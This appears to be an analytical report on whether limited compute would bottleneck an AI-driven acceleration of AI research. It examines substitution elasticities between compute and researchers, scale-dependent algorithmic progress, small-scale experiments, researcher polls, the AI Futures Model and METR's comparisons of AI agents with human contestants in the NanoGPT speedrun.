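An error of this kind doesn't change the slope if it is the same every year. Multiplying a company's research compute by 28 in every year, for example, only shifts the line up. But the slope would be biased if the ratio changed over time. If final training runs took a growing share of R&D compute over the decade, experimental compute grew more slowly than Whitfill and Wu assumed, and their estimate of 2.58 is too high. Epoch AI's figures cover about one year for each company, so they can't show whether the ratio changed.

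The fixed ratio is a bigger problem for the version with near-frontier experiments. If K is always a third of T, every company could run the same number of frontier experiments every year, so the theory's central quantity never varies. Compute also cancels out of the estimate, because it appears as K on the left of the equation and as T on the right. This leaves only the relationship between headcount and relative prices at a given level of training compute. The figure of −0.10 means that companies had about 1% more staff when wages were 10% higher relative to compute. That is weak evidence about experiments, even though the equation accounts for 98% of the variation in the data.

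Cunningham and colleagues, including Whitfill and Wu, call these findings inconclusive in a 2026 paper. As a much cheaper alternative to randomised budgets, they suggest asking research managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, with twice the compute and with twice both. In principle, one could work out γ, σ and λ from the three answers, but the managers would have to be remarkably precise, because with γ at 2/3 and λ at 1, doubling the researchers raises progress by 23% if σ is 0.71 and by 30% if it is 2.58.

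### The speed ceiling

Without good data on AI research, one can use an estimate of σ from another field. An Epoch AI blog post took its value from a 2014 study by Ezra Oberfield and Devesh Raval, which estimated the elasticity of substitution between labour and capital in American manufacturing at 0.7. The post argued that if experiments and insight complement each other that strongly, progress driven by software alone would stall before efficiency had improved tenfold.

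Tom Davidson of the think tank Forethought quoted the post in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) and tried to reconstruct its reasoning. When ρ is negative, L^ρ shrinks to zero as labour grows without limit, and research effort approaches γ^(1/ρ)·K. With compute held at today's level, research could therefore go at most γ^(1/ρ) times its present speed. A σ of 0.7 corresponds to a ρ of about −0.4. Davidson gave compute and labour equal weight, so γ is 0.5 and the ceiling is 0.5^−2.5, or about 6 times today's speed.

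Equal weights are generous to labour. The cost shares in OpenAI's budget put γ nearer 2/3, and that lowers every ceiling.

| ρ | σ | Ceiling with γ = 1/2 | Ceiling with γ = 2/3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 0.50 | 2 | 1.5 |
| −0.5 | 0.67 | 4 | 2.3 |
| −0.4 | 0.71 | 6 | 2.8 |
| −0.2 | 0.83 | 32 | 7.6 |
| −0.15 | 0.87 | 102 | 15 |
| −0.1 | 0.91 | 1,024 | 58 |
| 0 | 1 | none | none |

The ceiling on research speed is proportional to compute, K, so halving a laboratory's compute halves its ceiling. With γ at 2/3 and σ at 0.71, unlimited researchers could then bring the laboratory to only 1.4 times its speed before the cut.

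Economists' estimates of ρ run from about −1.2 to −0.15. Growiec and colleagues estimate a σ of 0.7 to 0.8 for American research as a whole, which is a ρ of about −0.43 to −0.25, so low estimates don't come only from studies of factories. Even Whitfill and Wu's estimate using near-frontier experiments doesn't rule out a σ of 0.7. When they allowed for errors in their data, its standard error grew from 0.18 to 0.42, which puts 0.7 just within two standard errors of the estimate.

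### Davidson's case for weaker bottlenecks

Davidson accepts the arithmetic but doubts that these estimates apply to AI research. Studies of σ usually compare situations where the ratio of labour to capital differs by about a factor of two. Automating research could raise that ratio by many factors of ten, a range over which nobody has tested the CES function.

The estimates also tend to be higher over longer periods. Charles Jones suggested in 2003 that this is because firms need time to invent methods that use a new mix of workers and machines well. When a factory suddenly gains workers, they crowd around the same machines at first. Davidson thinks AI systems working as researchers could make this adjustment in days or weeks. In the extreme case, enough of them could work through the arithmetic of a neural network and need no experiments on chips. Davidson credits this idea to the AI safety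 researcher Ryan Greenblatt. But AI researchers run on chips too, so this would swap one use of compute for another.

Davidson's argument about experiments is more specific to AI. Researchers need computing operations only to run experiments. When an algorithm becomes twice as efficient, the same chips can run twice as many experiments at a given level of capability, so the number of experiments can grow even if the supply of chips doesn't. A sceptic can answer that only near-frontier experiments count, such as those that use at least 1% of a laboratory's compute, and that better algorithms don't increase their number. Davidson replies that training runs have grown much faster than the world's supply of AI compute, so the world can run far fewer near-frontier experiments than it could ten years ago, yet algorithmic progress has not slowed.

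That reply is weaker for a single company than for the world. A company whose budget for a model grows from $1 million to $100 million can still spend half of it on 500 experiments, each at a thousandth of full scale. In 2024, OpenAI spent at least nine times as much on other R&D compute as on final training runs. Without a comparable figure for 2015, we cannot tell whether its supply of large experiments has shrunk.

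Davidson puts more weight on the ceilings. From conversations with AI researchers, he concluded that unlimited thinking would let a laboratory design better experiments, run smaller ones, stop the hopeless ones early and tune all its software. A washing-machine factory has no equivalent of smaller experiments. He finds a ceiling below 10 implausible and one below 30 somewhat implausible, which rules out nearly all the economists' estimates. He also argues that a laboratory needs only one route to better AI that uses little compute, so the route with the highest ρ will matter most. His preferred range for ρ is −0.2 to 0, or a σ between 0.83 and 1.

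This part of the argument depends on γ. With equal weights, a ρ of −0.2 gives a ceiling of 32, which Davidson can accept. With γ at 2/3, the same ρ gives a ceiling of 7.6, which he would call implausible, and a ceiling of 30 requires a ρ of about −0.12. Anyone who shares his intuition about ceilings and accepts the evidence from budgets should put ρ even closer to zero than he does. Someone without that intuition can accept a low ceiling, a position Davidson thinks is worth exploring.

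He also says that the choice within his range makes little difference until research labour has grown about 100,000-fold. But the gap is noticeable earlier. With a thousand times the labour and equal weights, research goes 10 times faster if ρ is −0.2 and 32 times faster if it is 0. In a compute shortage, even the difference between Davidson's and Epoch AI's values of ρ has little effect. With γ at 2/3, a laboratory that loses 90% of its compute keeps 18% of its research effort if ρ is −0.4, 19% if it is −0.2 and 22% if it is 0.

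### Starting conditions

Greenblatt objected to the calculation in a comment on the essay on LessWrong, an online forum, arguing that a ceiling of a few times today's speed depends on treating today as a special starting point. Suppose the world had its present compute but only one AI researcher, Bob, who is as able as the median employee of an AI company but thinks ten times more slowly. The same ρ would then imply that billions of superintelligent researchers could make progress only about four times faster than Bob, yet real laboratories are already far more than four times faster than he would be. The function is also symmetric, so people with today's researchers and a single abacus could have used the same argument to conclude that modern chips would barely help.

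Davidson answered that the calculation holds only when neither input is already a hard bottleneck. Companies pay top researchers very high salaries, and researchers constantly ask for more compute, so both are currently worth a lot at the margin, which is why he gave them equal weights. In Bob's world, equal weights would not be a reasonable starting point, because Bob couldn't use the chips he had and extra ones would be worth almost nothing.

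Greenblatt's argument from history was harder to answer. He estimates that compute for AI experiments has grown by about eight orders of magnitude since 2012, and the number of people working on frontier AI by three or four. If ρ is −0.4 and compute and researchers have equal weights today, compute would have been such a severe bottleneck in 2012 that doubling the number of researchers would have sped up progress by only about 1%, which Greenblatt thinks is wrong. A low σ also implies that companies should spend a shrinking share of their budgets on compute as it gets cheaper, but their spending on compute has soared.

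Davidson found this compelling and moved further towards a ρ above −0.2 for any function that measures compute in operations. He thought the objection was much weaker against a function that counts near-frontier experiments. He guessed that the number of these experiments has stayed flat or fallen slightly over the past decade, while effective research labour has grown perhaps tenfold. With ρ at −0.4, the elasticity of progress to labour would have fallen from about 0.7 to 0.5, so compute would have become more of a bottleneck, but adding researchers would still have helped. Companies would have had to spend more and more on compute to keep the number of experiments constant, which is consistent with what they have spent.

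### More researchers or better ones

All these functions measure labour as a quantity, but a laboratory short of compute might gain more from stronger researchers than from more of them. Davidson cites a survey that asked eight AI researchers how much faster AI would progress if every researcher were as good as the best employee instead of the median one. Their median guess was six times. Eight guesses are weak evidence, but six times equals the ceiling that a σ of 0.7 implies with equal weights, and is twice the ceiling with γ at 2/3. If the guess is even roughly right, better researchers get around a compute bottleneck in a way that the manufacturing estimates don't capture.

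*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) makes a different criticism of the treatment of labour. Treating labour as a single quantity implies, implausibly, that enough first-year computer science students would do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models. Tadepalli instead divides research into tasks, some of which AI can perform and some of which only people can. He sets σ between tasks at 0.61, a value taken from GATE, Epoch AI's model of the economic effects of automation. His range runs from 0 to 0.83, which is where Davidson's range begins. His model includes the compute that runs AI researchers but not the compute used for experiments, so his σ can't show how well people replace experimental compute. It is also another value borrowed from outside AI research, since the models he draws on rely on estimates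 for capital and labour in the wider economy.

Greenblatt also offered a thought experiment about researcher quality, in which a company has all of OpenAI's resources but is staffed by aliens who think ten times more slowly and whose best researcher is only as good as OpenAI's median technical employee. He expects this company would progress perhaps ten times more slowly than OpenAI. If so, a company whose staff were all as good as OpenAI's best and thought ten times faster should progress perhaps ten times faster, since it would be surprising if the gains stopped at exactly the level of OpenAI's present researchers. Davidson considers this the strongest argument against the version with near-frontier experiments. Rejecting it requires claiming that extra compute would be useless to the aliens, but they could still use it to search automatically through model designs.

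Better researchers can make up for some lost compute. If each researcher became ten times as productive, a laboratory with γ = 2/3 could lose 48% of its compute without slowing down if σ is 0.71, 57% if σ is 0.83 and 68% if σ is 1.

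## Do better algorithms depend on having more compute?

Better researchers can make up for a shortage of compute only if the algorithms they find work well on the compute they still have. Some algorithms help more at larger scales, so part of what looks like research progress comes from growth in compute, and that part stops when compute stops growing. Most forecasters instead assume that an algorithm that halves the compute needed to train a small model also halves it for a large one, so that a laboratory can substitute algorithmic efficiency for training compute at any scale.

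### One multiplier for every scale

Researchers compare two algorithms by their compute-equivalent gain, the factor by which the newer one cuts the compute needed to reach the same result. The result is usually the loss, which measures how badly a model predicts text. As training compute C rises, loss falls along a curve known as a scaling law:

L − E = a·C^(−b)

No model can get below E, because text is partly unpredictable. The values of a and b depend on the algorithm. If a new algorithm changes a but not b, its gain is the same at every scale. If it raises b from b₁ to b₂, the gain grows in proportion to C^(b₂/b₁ − 1), where C is the compute the new algorithm uses. If b rises from 0.05 to 0.06, for example, ten times the compute raises the gain by 58%.

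In 2024 Anson Ho and others estimated from hundreds of language models that algorithms became about 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. They found little change in scaling exponents, so a single multiplier seemed enough to describe the gain at any scale. Parker Whitfill later argued that the estimate could be about ten times too high, because models trained with more compute also tend to use it more efficiently.

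*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), the study behind the Epoch Capabilities Index, uses a similar assumption. It estimates the rise in score per unit of compute from families of models built the same way, applies that slope to all models, and counts the rest of the improvement as algorithmic progress. The result depends heavily on the slope, with efficiency rising threefold each year using the Llama 2 family and twentyfold using Llama 3.1. If an algorithm changed the slope, the gain would also depend on scale, a case the study leaves for future work.

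### Taking a small Transformer apart

Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tested the assumption in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*. They started with a small Transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models. It had 3.6 million parameters (the numbers a model learns in training). They changed one component at a time and measured how much compute each version needed to reach the same loss.

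| Change | Gain in compute efficiency |
|---|---|
| Normalising the numbers before each layer instead of after it | 1.87 |
| Updating parameters with the AdamW method instead of plain gradient descent (SGD) | 1.67 |
| Rotary instead of sinusoidal encoding of word positions | 1.44 |
| SwiGLU instead of GeLU activation function | 1.17 |
| Newer schedule for the learning rate | less than 1.05 |

The changes gained less together than their separate gains multiplied would predict. Undoing four of them at once, all except AdamW, should have made the model 3.55 times less efficient, but it became only 1.33 times less efficient. Gundlach and colleagues also compared the modern Transformer with an LSTM, the leading design for language models before 2017. Multiplying the separate gains predicted a factor of 21.7, but the trained models gave 7.9. They attribute the gap to old parts working badly in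 a new design. A Model T engine would do worse in a modern car than it did in a Model T, so swapping one part at a time exaggerates what each part contributed. The measured figures depend somewhat on method. They come from fitted curves, and comparing individual training runs instead gives 2.7 rather than 1.33, and 5.9 rather than 7.9.

The total rises to about 76 if we add other studies' generous estimates for better data, better ways of splitting text into units, and mixture-of-experts models (which use only part of the network for each word). Ho's figure of 22,000 is nearly 300 times larger.

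### The gap that widens with scale

To look for the missing progress, Gundlach and colleagues trained LSTMs and Transformers with from 1.6 million parameters to about 20 million for the LSTMs and 29 million for the Transformers. The exponent b was 0.067 for LSTMs and 0.093 for Transformers. At the highest loss they compared, the LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as the Transformer, and at a lower loss it needed 29 times as much. With these exponents, each tenfold increase in the Transformer's compute multiplies this ratio by about 2.4.

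The changes made to Transformers after 2017 had a much smaller effect on the exponent, which was 0.089 for the old version, so Gundlach and colleagues treat the gain from these changes as constant. But extending the two fitted curves over seven orders of magnitude roughly doubles that gain.

A second large change concerned how to divide compute between a bigger model and more training text. In 2020 Jared Kaplan and others at OpenAI recommended using most extra compute to make models larger. Under their rule, a model with ten times the compute is 5.4 times larger and trains on 1.9 times as much text. In 2022 a DeepMind team led by Jordan Hoffmann found, in work known as Chinchilla after its model, that both should grow at the same rate, about 3.2 times each. Gundlach and colleagues calculated how much compute Kaplan's rule wastes if Hoffmann's scaling law is correct, without training models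 to test it. The two rules perform similarly at the scales Kaplan tested, but the gain from switching to Hoffmann's is 3.7-fold at 1.3×10^22 operations and about 46-fold at 10^25. This assumes that developers followed Kaplan's rule until 2022, and for many models that isn't publicly known.

At 1.3×10^22 operations, the level that the trend for notable models had reached by 2023, the reconstructed gains are as follows.

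| Change | Gain | Share of the total, in logarithms |
|---|---|---|
| LSTM to Transformer scaled by Kaplan's rule | 352 | 72% |
| Kaplan's rule to Chinchilla's | 3.7 | 16% |
| Mixture of experts and smaller changes | 2.6 | 12% |
| All together | 3,360 | 100% |

The two scale-dependent changes make up 88% of the total. The share could be higher, because Gundlach and colleagues count mixture of experts as a constant twofold gain. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* cites two studies in which the gain grew with compute. One found a 7-fold gain at 10^22 operations, and the other found a 20-fold gain at 10^20. Counting mixture of experts as scale-dependent, even at a twofold gain, would raise the share to about 97%.

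For a model trained with only 10^16 operations, by contrast, a decade of algorithmic progress amounts to a factor of about 20, less than the factor of 32 that Moore's law would give for hardware. Over 2012 to 2023, that is a factor of 1.3 a year, compared with 2.1 at the larger scale. If research effort tripled every year, the returns to research, r, would be about 0.25 at the small scale and 0.7 at the larger one. Both values of r are rough, since nobody has measured research effort for the whole period. But the gap between them is a reason to doubt that an r estimated while compute was growing fast would still hold if that growth stopped.

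The choice of baseline also changes the apparent rate of progress. Training compute for notable models grew about 4.1-fold a year. On the fitted curves, that growth alone increases the advantage of mixture-of-experts Transformers over LSTMs by 63% a year, even with no new algorithms. If compute only doubled each year, the increase would be about 27%. The advantage of mixture-of-experts models over ordinary Transformers stays constant at twofold.

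### How far the curves reach

The largest runs in these experiments used roughly 10^17 operations, so the 2023 figures extrapolate the curves to about 100,000 times more compute. A check at an intermediate scale is encouraging. At 2017 levels of compute, the curves put the Transformer's advantage at a factor of 77, compared with Ho's estimate of 60 and another team's estimate of 20 to 50 at around 10^19 operations.

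Small errors in the exponents matter much more at 10^22 operations. When Gundlach and colleagues varied the gap between the LSTM and Transformer exponents by 25% in either direction, keeping the measured loss at 10^16 operations fixed, the total gain ranged from 485 to 35,860. The two scale-dependent changes still accounted for most of the gain, so the finding that they dominate is better supported than the figure of 3,360.

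Tuning may also have skewed the comparison in favor of Transformers. Small models are sensitive to hyperparameters, the settings engineers choose before training, such as the learning rate. Gundlach and colleagues tried eight learning rates at each of eleven model sizes, and they accept that a wider search might narrow the gap or even change the exponents. They found very little earlier work on scaling LSTMs to guide them, whereas researchers have spent years learning how to scale Transformers.

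The experiments also cover innovations only up to 2023 and measure only how well a model predicts text. Much recent progress comes from reinforcement learning, in which a model practises on problems with checkable answers. Forethought thinks the gains from this method probably depend on scale too, since a model has to solve some problems before training can reinforce its successes, and small models often solve too few. No one has measured how the gain from reinforcement learning changes with compute.

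### Which advances needed large compute to find

An algorithm can be more useful at large scale and still be easy to discover at small scale. A laboratory that loses compute would gain less from such an algorithm but could still find it. If discovery itself requires large-scale experiments, the laboratory may not find the algorithm at all.

*How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?* (Josephson, 2025) divides past algorithmic advances into two groups. Compute-independent advances help at small scales and keep helping as models grow, while compute-dependent ones help little, or even do harm, until compute is plentiful. Josephson's team at the University of Chicago sorted advances by reading about successive models in the GPT, BERT, LLaMA and DeepSeek families, then tested some of the advances on a version of GPT-2 with about 165 million parameters. Three compute-independent advances together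 gave a gain of about 3.5x. Josephson cites gains of 10x to 50x or more for compute-dependent advances, above all the Transformer, and attributes perhaps 99% of all past gains to this group.

The 99% figure is hard to reproduce. On the logarithmic scale that Gundlach and colleagues use, a 50-fold gain from the Transformer and a 3.5-fold gain from the rest would make the Transformer's share 76%. The classification is also shaky, because the team tested only one model size and otherwise relied on the literature. One of Josephson's examples, multi-query attention, saves memory when a model runs but brings no gain in training, so it is weak evidence of how training gains grow with scale.

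The Transformer, his main example, already beat the LSTM by a factor of 7.9 in Gundlach's runs when trained with about 10^15 operations, a trivial amount for any AI company. A laboratory with very little compute could have discovered the Transformer, though such a laboratory would have gained far less from it. Chinchilla's rule is a better example of a discovery that needed scale, because Kaplan's rule was about as good at the sizes Kaplan tested. Later studies traced Kaplan's mistake partly to his use of small models.

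Forethought adds that more compute makes a scale-dependent algorithm easier to notice. Even a badly built Transformer would easily beat an LSTM at today's scale, so researchers need less skill to see that the idea works. Such an algorithm is also more useful if it is discovered late, because there is more compute to run it on. A delay in research therefore does less harm in the long run if compute recovers in the meantime.

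### Can small runs stand in for large ones?

How much a compute shortage hurts research depends on how small an experiment can be and still give correct results. Josephson accepts Davidson's point that progress has not slowed as near-frontier experiments became rarer, but replies that "small" experiments have grown. A leading laboratory's small experiment may now use hundreds of H100 chips, enough to reveal many effects that once required a frontier run.

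In *Small-Scale Experiments*, Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026) trained models of 4 million to 34 million parameters to fit a scaling law, then checked it on models of up to 268 million. They saw no scaling law when they tried 4 or 16 combinations of hyperparameters at each size. One appeared with 64 combinations and became accurate with 256. Small models were harder to tune, as only 7.9% of random combinations came close to the best loss at 4 million parameters, compared with 28.1% at 134 million. Earlier researchers who concluded that small models are unreliable had often not tuned them enough.

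Careful tuning takes little compute at this size. If data grows in proportion to model size, training compute rises with the square of model size, so 256 runs at 4 million parameters use about 0.4% as much compute as a single run at a billion. A laboratory short of compute could therefore replace some large experiments with many small ones and more work by researchers or agents. Counting only near-frontier experiments would miss this substitution.

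However, Lourie and colleagues found that their curves predicted well over only about one order of magnitude, after which sampling errors grew quickly. They also tried their method on whether to normalise before or after each layer, a question that had taken the field nearly three years to settle. Normalising before was easier to tune and better at every scale where they could trust the results. But when they let each design have its own floor E, the extrapolated curves eventually favoured normalising after, which is wrong by today's practice. A laboratory testing a new idea would not know the right answer in advance, as they did when they chose this test. Gundlach's extrapolation covers five orders of magnitude, so it warrants even more caution.

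Companies that build large models use bigger tests. Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes testing every change on a ladder of models, from about 300 million to 6 billion active parameters (those the model uses for each word), before training a model with 23.4 billion. Engineers accepted a change only if it improved compute efficiency reliably across the ladder, and treated differences below 5% as noise. The final model performed as expected from the smaller ones, over four orders of magnitude of compute. But models with fewer than 0.5 billion active parameters gave "little signal".

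If every run trains on the same amount of text per parameter, a 0.5-billion-parameter run uses about 1/2,200 of the final run's compute, and a 6-billion-parameter run uses about 1/15. The smallest useful test was therefore tiny relative to the final model, but it took about 1.5×10^21 operations, roughly 10,000 times more than Gundlach's biggest run. Reflection AI did not search hundreds of settings for each idea, which may explain why it needed much larger models than Lourie and colleagues did.

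The evidence is mixed on whether small models can guide data choices for larger ones. In *Can Small Training Runs Reliably Guide Data Curation?* (2025), small models ranked training datasets almost the same way as larger ones, with a rank correlation above 0.90, as long as the learning rate was low. But in *Selecting Repetition Counts Across Model Scales in Data-Constrained Pretraining* (2026), repeating text derived from Wikipedia 36 times beat repeating it 24 times for a model with 35 million parameters, while 24 repetitions worked better at 80 million.

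Predicting loss is also easier than picking the better of two algorithms. *Bridging Compute- and Data-Optimal Pretraining* (2026) fitted a law to models of 14 million and 30 million parameters and predicted the loss of models up to 600 million with a typical error of about 8%. On Gundlach's Transformer curve, an 8% difference in loss corresponds to at least a doubling of compute, a larger gain than most single improvements bring. These predictions can guide a choice between algorithms only if their errors are similar for both.

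*Validity Threats for Foundation Model Research* (2026) argues that small runs alone can never show whether their results carry over to larger scales. A laboratory that loses compute can do much of its screening on small models, but it still needs larger runs to check the results.

### Would research redirect itself?

Cunningham and colleagues regard Gundlach's results as conclusive evidence against the single multiplier. To show how much could change, they replace the usual formula, in which capability is A·T (algorithmic efficiency times training compute), with an extreme one:

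capability = min(A, T)·T

In this case, better algorithms help only while algorithm quality (A) is below compute (T). With T at 100, raising A from 50 to 100 doubles capability, but raising it from 100 to 200 adds nothing. Once A has caught up with T, halving T cuts capability to a quarter instead of a half. If compute then stopped growing, progress would stop too, no matter how much algorithms improved.

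They then suggest that the same history may have another explanation, that researchers found algorithms that favour large scales because compute was growing. Nobody had much reason to look for methods suited to a fixed amount of compute, just as nobody today looks for an architecture that would need a million times more chips than exist, and could not test one anyway. If a shortage lasted, laboratories would look for algorithms that make better use of small training runs, as academic groups already do to some extent. Economists call this kind of response directed technical change.

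Gundlach's experiments cannot rule this out, because they tested components that had survived in large modern models, and a method that helped only small models would already have dropped out of use. Such methods do exist. Forethought cites a study which claims that filtering training data helps when compute is scarce but becomes counterproductive when it is plentiful. However, Josephson notes that DeepSeek, working under export controls, got its largest gains from methods that work best at scale.

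If better algorithms depend on having more compute, estimates of how fast research would go on fixed compute could therefore be too high or too low. Past progress at constant compute was slower than the headline figures, which suggests that future progress would be too. But Forethought points out that if each level of compute makes a different set of algorithms possible, past progress is a poor guide to how many remain to be found at today's level.

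Redirecting research also takes time, so it matters more for long shocks than for short ones. If training compute grows 4.5-fold a year, a one-off cut of 20% sets it back by less than two months, too short a delay to justify developing different algorithms. Years of slower growth would give laboratories the reason and the time to change direction, but until then they would have to work with algorithms chosen for a scale they had not reached.

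## What do researchers' own estimates and direct experiments show?

Budgets and scaling curves give only indirect evidence of how much compute is worth to a laboratory. Forecasters have also asked researchers how much faster or slower they would work with more or less compute, and METR (2026) gave AI agents a research task and a budget to see how much they could achieve with it. Researchers estimate that with a tenth of their compute, they would work at roughly 40% to 60% of their present speed, whereas the elasticity of 0.67 from OpenAI's budget implies 22%. Part of that gap exists because the two figures measure different things.

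### Asking researchers

In 2023 Micah Musser and others at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology published *The Main Resource Is the Human*, a survey of more than 400 AI researchers. Respondents more often felt short of talented people than of compute, though the heaviest users of compute worried most about running out of it. The sample came from the whole field, in which few people train the largest models. The survey shows which input researchers thought mattered more but not by how much, so it can't be used to calculate an elasticity.

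Kokotajlo and Lifland (2025) used two informal polls in *Takeoff Forecast*, which accompanied AI 2027, a scenario of rapid AI progress. The polls asked for numerical estimates of how much faster a researcher's work would go with ten times the compute and how much slower it would go with a tenth.

| Source of the estimate | Change in compute | Speed of research afterwards | Implied elasticity |
|---|---|---|---|
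| Twitter poll, 185 answers | 10 times as much | 1.2 to 2 times (median, towards the high end) | 0.08–0.30 |
| Slack poll, 6 AI safety researchers | 10 times as much | 1.18 times | 0.07 |
| Same Slack poll | a tenth | 0.6 times | 0.22 |
| Kokotajlo and Lifland's guess for one team | 5 times as much | 1.5 times | 0.25 |
| Kokotajlo and Lifland's guess for frontier researchers | a tenth | 0.4 times | 0.40 |

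The last column is the logarithm of the change in speed divided by the logarithm of the change in compute. Like the figures from computer vision, it combines λ with the output elasticity of compute. The 0.67 from OpenAI's budget is an output elasticity alone, so it must be multiplied by λ to be comparable. Using the λ of 0.39 from computer chess gives 0.26, close to the middle of the table.

The six safety researchers expected to lose much more from having a tenth of the compute than they would gain from having ten times as much, as one would expect if compute and researchers are complements. If λ is 1, a constant-elasticity function that fits both of their answers has a σ of about 0.64 and gives compute a weight of only 0.12. Six people are too few to estimate either number precisely, but the asymmetry means that a question about extra compute will understate the damage from a shortage.

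Kokotajlo and Lifland lowered the Slack answer from 0.6 to 0.4 because safety researchers probably need less compute than people at frontier companies do. That adjustment is a guess that nearly doubles the elasticity. They call the polls informal, with a small sample size and wide error bars, but "better than nothing".

The wording of the questions is another reason to suspect the raw answers are too low. Each respondent imagined a change in their own compute, and a researcher who loses chips alone can still build on what colleagues discover. When a whole company loses chips, those discoveries slow down too. But the answers could also be too high, because people with less compute can change what they work on, and someone answering a poll in a minute has probably not thought about how.

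In March 2024, five current or former employees of frontier AI companies imagined that everyone at their company had 30 AI copies, each working 30 times as fast, while compute kept growing as usual. Their guesses for the overall pace of progress ran from 1.5 to 20 times the current pace, with a geometric mean of about 5. When they instead guessed the contribution of each separate benefit, such as finding bugs before an experiment runs, those guesses multiplied to about 14, almost three times as high. Forethought's *Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?*, which reports interviews about this scenario, gives a range of 2 to 20 times. The interviewees expected that the time experiments take would hold back progress even with abundant labour, but that AI labour could get far more insight from each unit of compute.

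Kokotajlo and Lifland doubled the estimate from 5 to 10 to get the effect on algorithms alone, since larger training runs account for about half of current progress. Ten times the progress from 900 times the labour implies a labour elasticity of 0.34. If σ is 1, adding their compute elasticity of 0.40 gives a λ of 0.74 and an output elasticity of compute of 0.54, which is between the figures from computer vision and OpenAI's budget. The calculation treats one faster researcher as equivalent to several slower ones, and both inputs include a forecaster's adjustment, so it shows only that the survey and budget estimates are consistent with each other.

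### The AI Futures Model

The most detailed use of these judgments is in AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025), a forecast that Kokotajlo, Lifland and others published in December 2025. Research effort in the model is the product of two things. Research taste is skill at choosing experiments and learning from them. Experiment throughput, X, depends on compute and coding:

X = [a·(C^0.65)^ρ + (1−a)·(L^0.5)^ρ]^(1/ρ), with ρ = −0.155

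C is experimental compute and L is the combined coding work of people and AI systems, both measured relative to today. The exponents 0.65 and 0.5 add diminishing returns, so ten times the compute counts as 4.5 times as much, and a hundred times the coding work counts as ten times as much. The rest of the formula is the constant-elasticity function with a σ of 0.87, which makes compute and coding mild complements.

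Drawing on polls and interviews, the forecasters estimated that ten times the compute would raise research effort about 2.5-fold, a hundred times the coders would double it, and unlimited coders would raise it at most 15-fold. With *a* set to 0.66, the formula reproduces all three estimates and also gives the effect of losing compute.

| Compute left | Throughput left, AI Futures Model | Research effort left, output elasticity 0.67 and σ = 1 |
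|---|---|---|
| 80% | 91% | 86% |
| 50% | 74% | 63% |
| 10% | 36% | 22% |

For small changes, the model's elasticity is 0.43, the product of a and 0.65. The exponents on C and L already include the waste from running more research in parallel, which the budget method represents separately with λ. The two columns would nearly agree for small cuts if λ were about 0.64. As AI systems make coding cheaper, compute limits the laboratory more, and the model's elasticity rises towards a limit of 0.65.

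The AI Futures Project says that only some of the model's parameters rest on data and that the rest are "intuitive guesses". The ceiling of 15 is one of the weakest, with a 90% interval from 2 to about 200. It applies only to coding. Better research taste multiplies throughput and can push research past this ceiling, so it isn't comparable with the ceilings Davidson discussed. The estimates also required imagining conditions nobody has worked in. Lifland notes that the model omits any shift towards research that uses less compute, so it may exaggerate how much a laboratory with abundant coding work would slow down in a compute shortage.

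In the previous version of the forecast, only labour drove progress in software. According to *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025), adding experimental compute delayed the predicted arrival of a superhuman coder by about a year, out of a total delay of about five years. The AI Futures Project's 2026 update explicitly simulates the leading company's training run, which lets users test policies that reduce compute, but the parameter revisions it describes in detail concern research taste.

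METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) reduced the model's 33 parameters to 8. Its forecast date depended most on how quickly software improvements become harder to find and how fast automation spreads. The other parameters had modest effects, so an accurate forecast would do little to show whether the guesses about compute are right.

### Groups with more and less compute

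Comparing what researchers achieve with different amounts of compute avoids relying on their guesses about how compute affects their work. Universities seem a natural place to make this comparison, because many groups there have a few chips while others have hundreds.

Nur Ahmed and Muntasir Wahed studied 171,394 papers from 57 computer science conferences in *The De-democratization of AI* (2020). They found that after deep learning took off in 2012, large technology companies and universities ranked in the world's top 50 increased their presence at the major AI conferences, while lower-ranked universities lost ground. They used other conferences to estimate what would have happened without deep learning. Their analysis of the papers' text supported access to compute as the explanation.

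Their method gives good reason to think that deep learning caused the divergence, but deep learning also raised the value of large datasets and of the few people who knew how to train the models. Rich institutions had an advantage in compute, data and expertise. The share of conference papers is also a poor measure of research speed, because a group without GPUs may write just as many papers about problems that don't need them, and its publication record would not show what it lost.

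Compute grants are hard to evaluate for the same reason. Reviewers give chips to groups that already look promising, and those groups would probably have done better anyway, so comparing winners with everyone else exaggerates the effect of the grant. Comparing applicants just above and just below the funding line would remove most of this bias, and a lottery among qualified applicants would remove all of it.

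METR interviewed two people who compete in the NanoGPT speedrun, a contest to train a small language model as fast as possible. One worked mostly on a free Google Colab chip, spent about $3,000 of his own money and set 18 records. The other received more than $3,000 of compute from a sponsor, Prime Intellect, and set 8. It is hard to infer the effect of compute from this comparison, because the competitor without a sponsor had also spent about 500 hours in a year thinking and talking about ideas, and neither knows what he would have done with the other's chips.

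Even a perfect study of university grants would cover a different range of compute from the one frontier laboratories work in. Going from one GPU to eight lets a group train models it could not train before. A frontier laboratory that goes from 100,000 chips to 50,000 can run fewer experiments, but still nearly every kind.

### AI agents on a budget

Unlike a human researcher, an AI agent can attempt the same task many times from the same starting point. In July 2026 METR used this to compare agents with people on the NanoGPT speedrun. Contestants train a model of 124 million parameters on eight H100 chips until it predicts text to a fixed standard, and the fastest time wins. They set 82 records between May 2024 and April 2026, cutting the time from about 45 minutes to under two. In an earlier post, METR (2026) counted four recent records credited to AI agents.

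METR measures the expenditure horizon, the budget at which an agent and a human make equal progress. The agent makes more progress than the human on smaller budgets and less on larger ones. To find the horizon, METR had to estimate the cost of human progress. Two contestants recalled spending about 142 hours on six records that together cut the time by 9.8%. METR also used a language model to estimate the work behind every record, then raised those estimates by 58% because they were lower than the contestants' own. The result was about 16 hours for each 1% improvement, or roughly $2,500 at $150 an hour.

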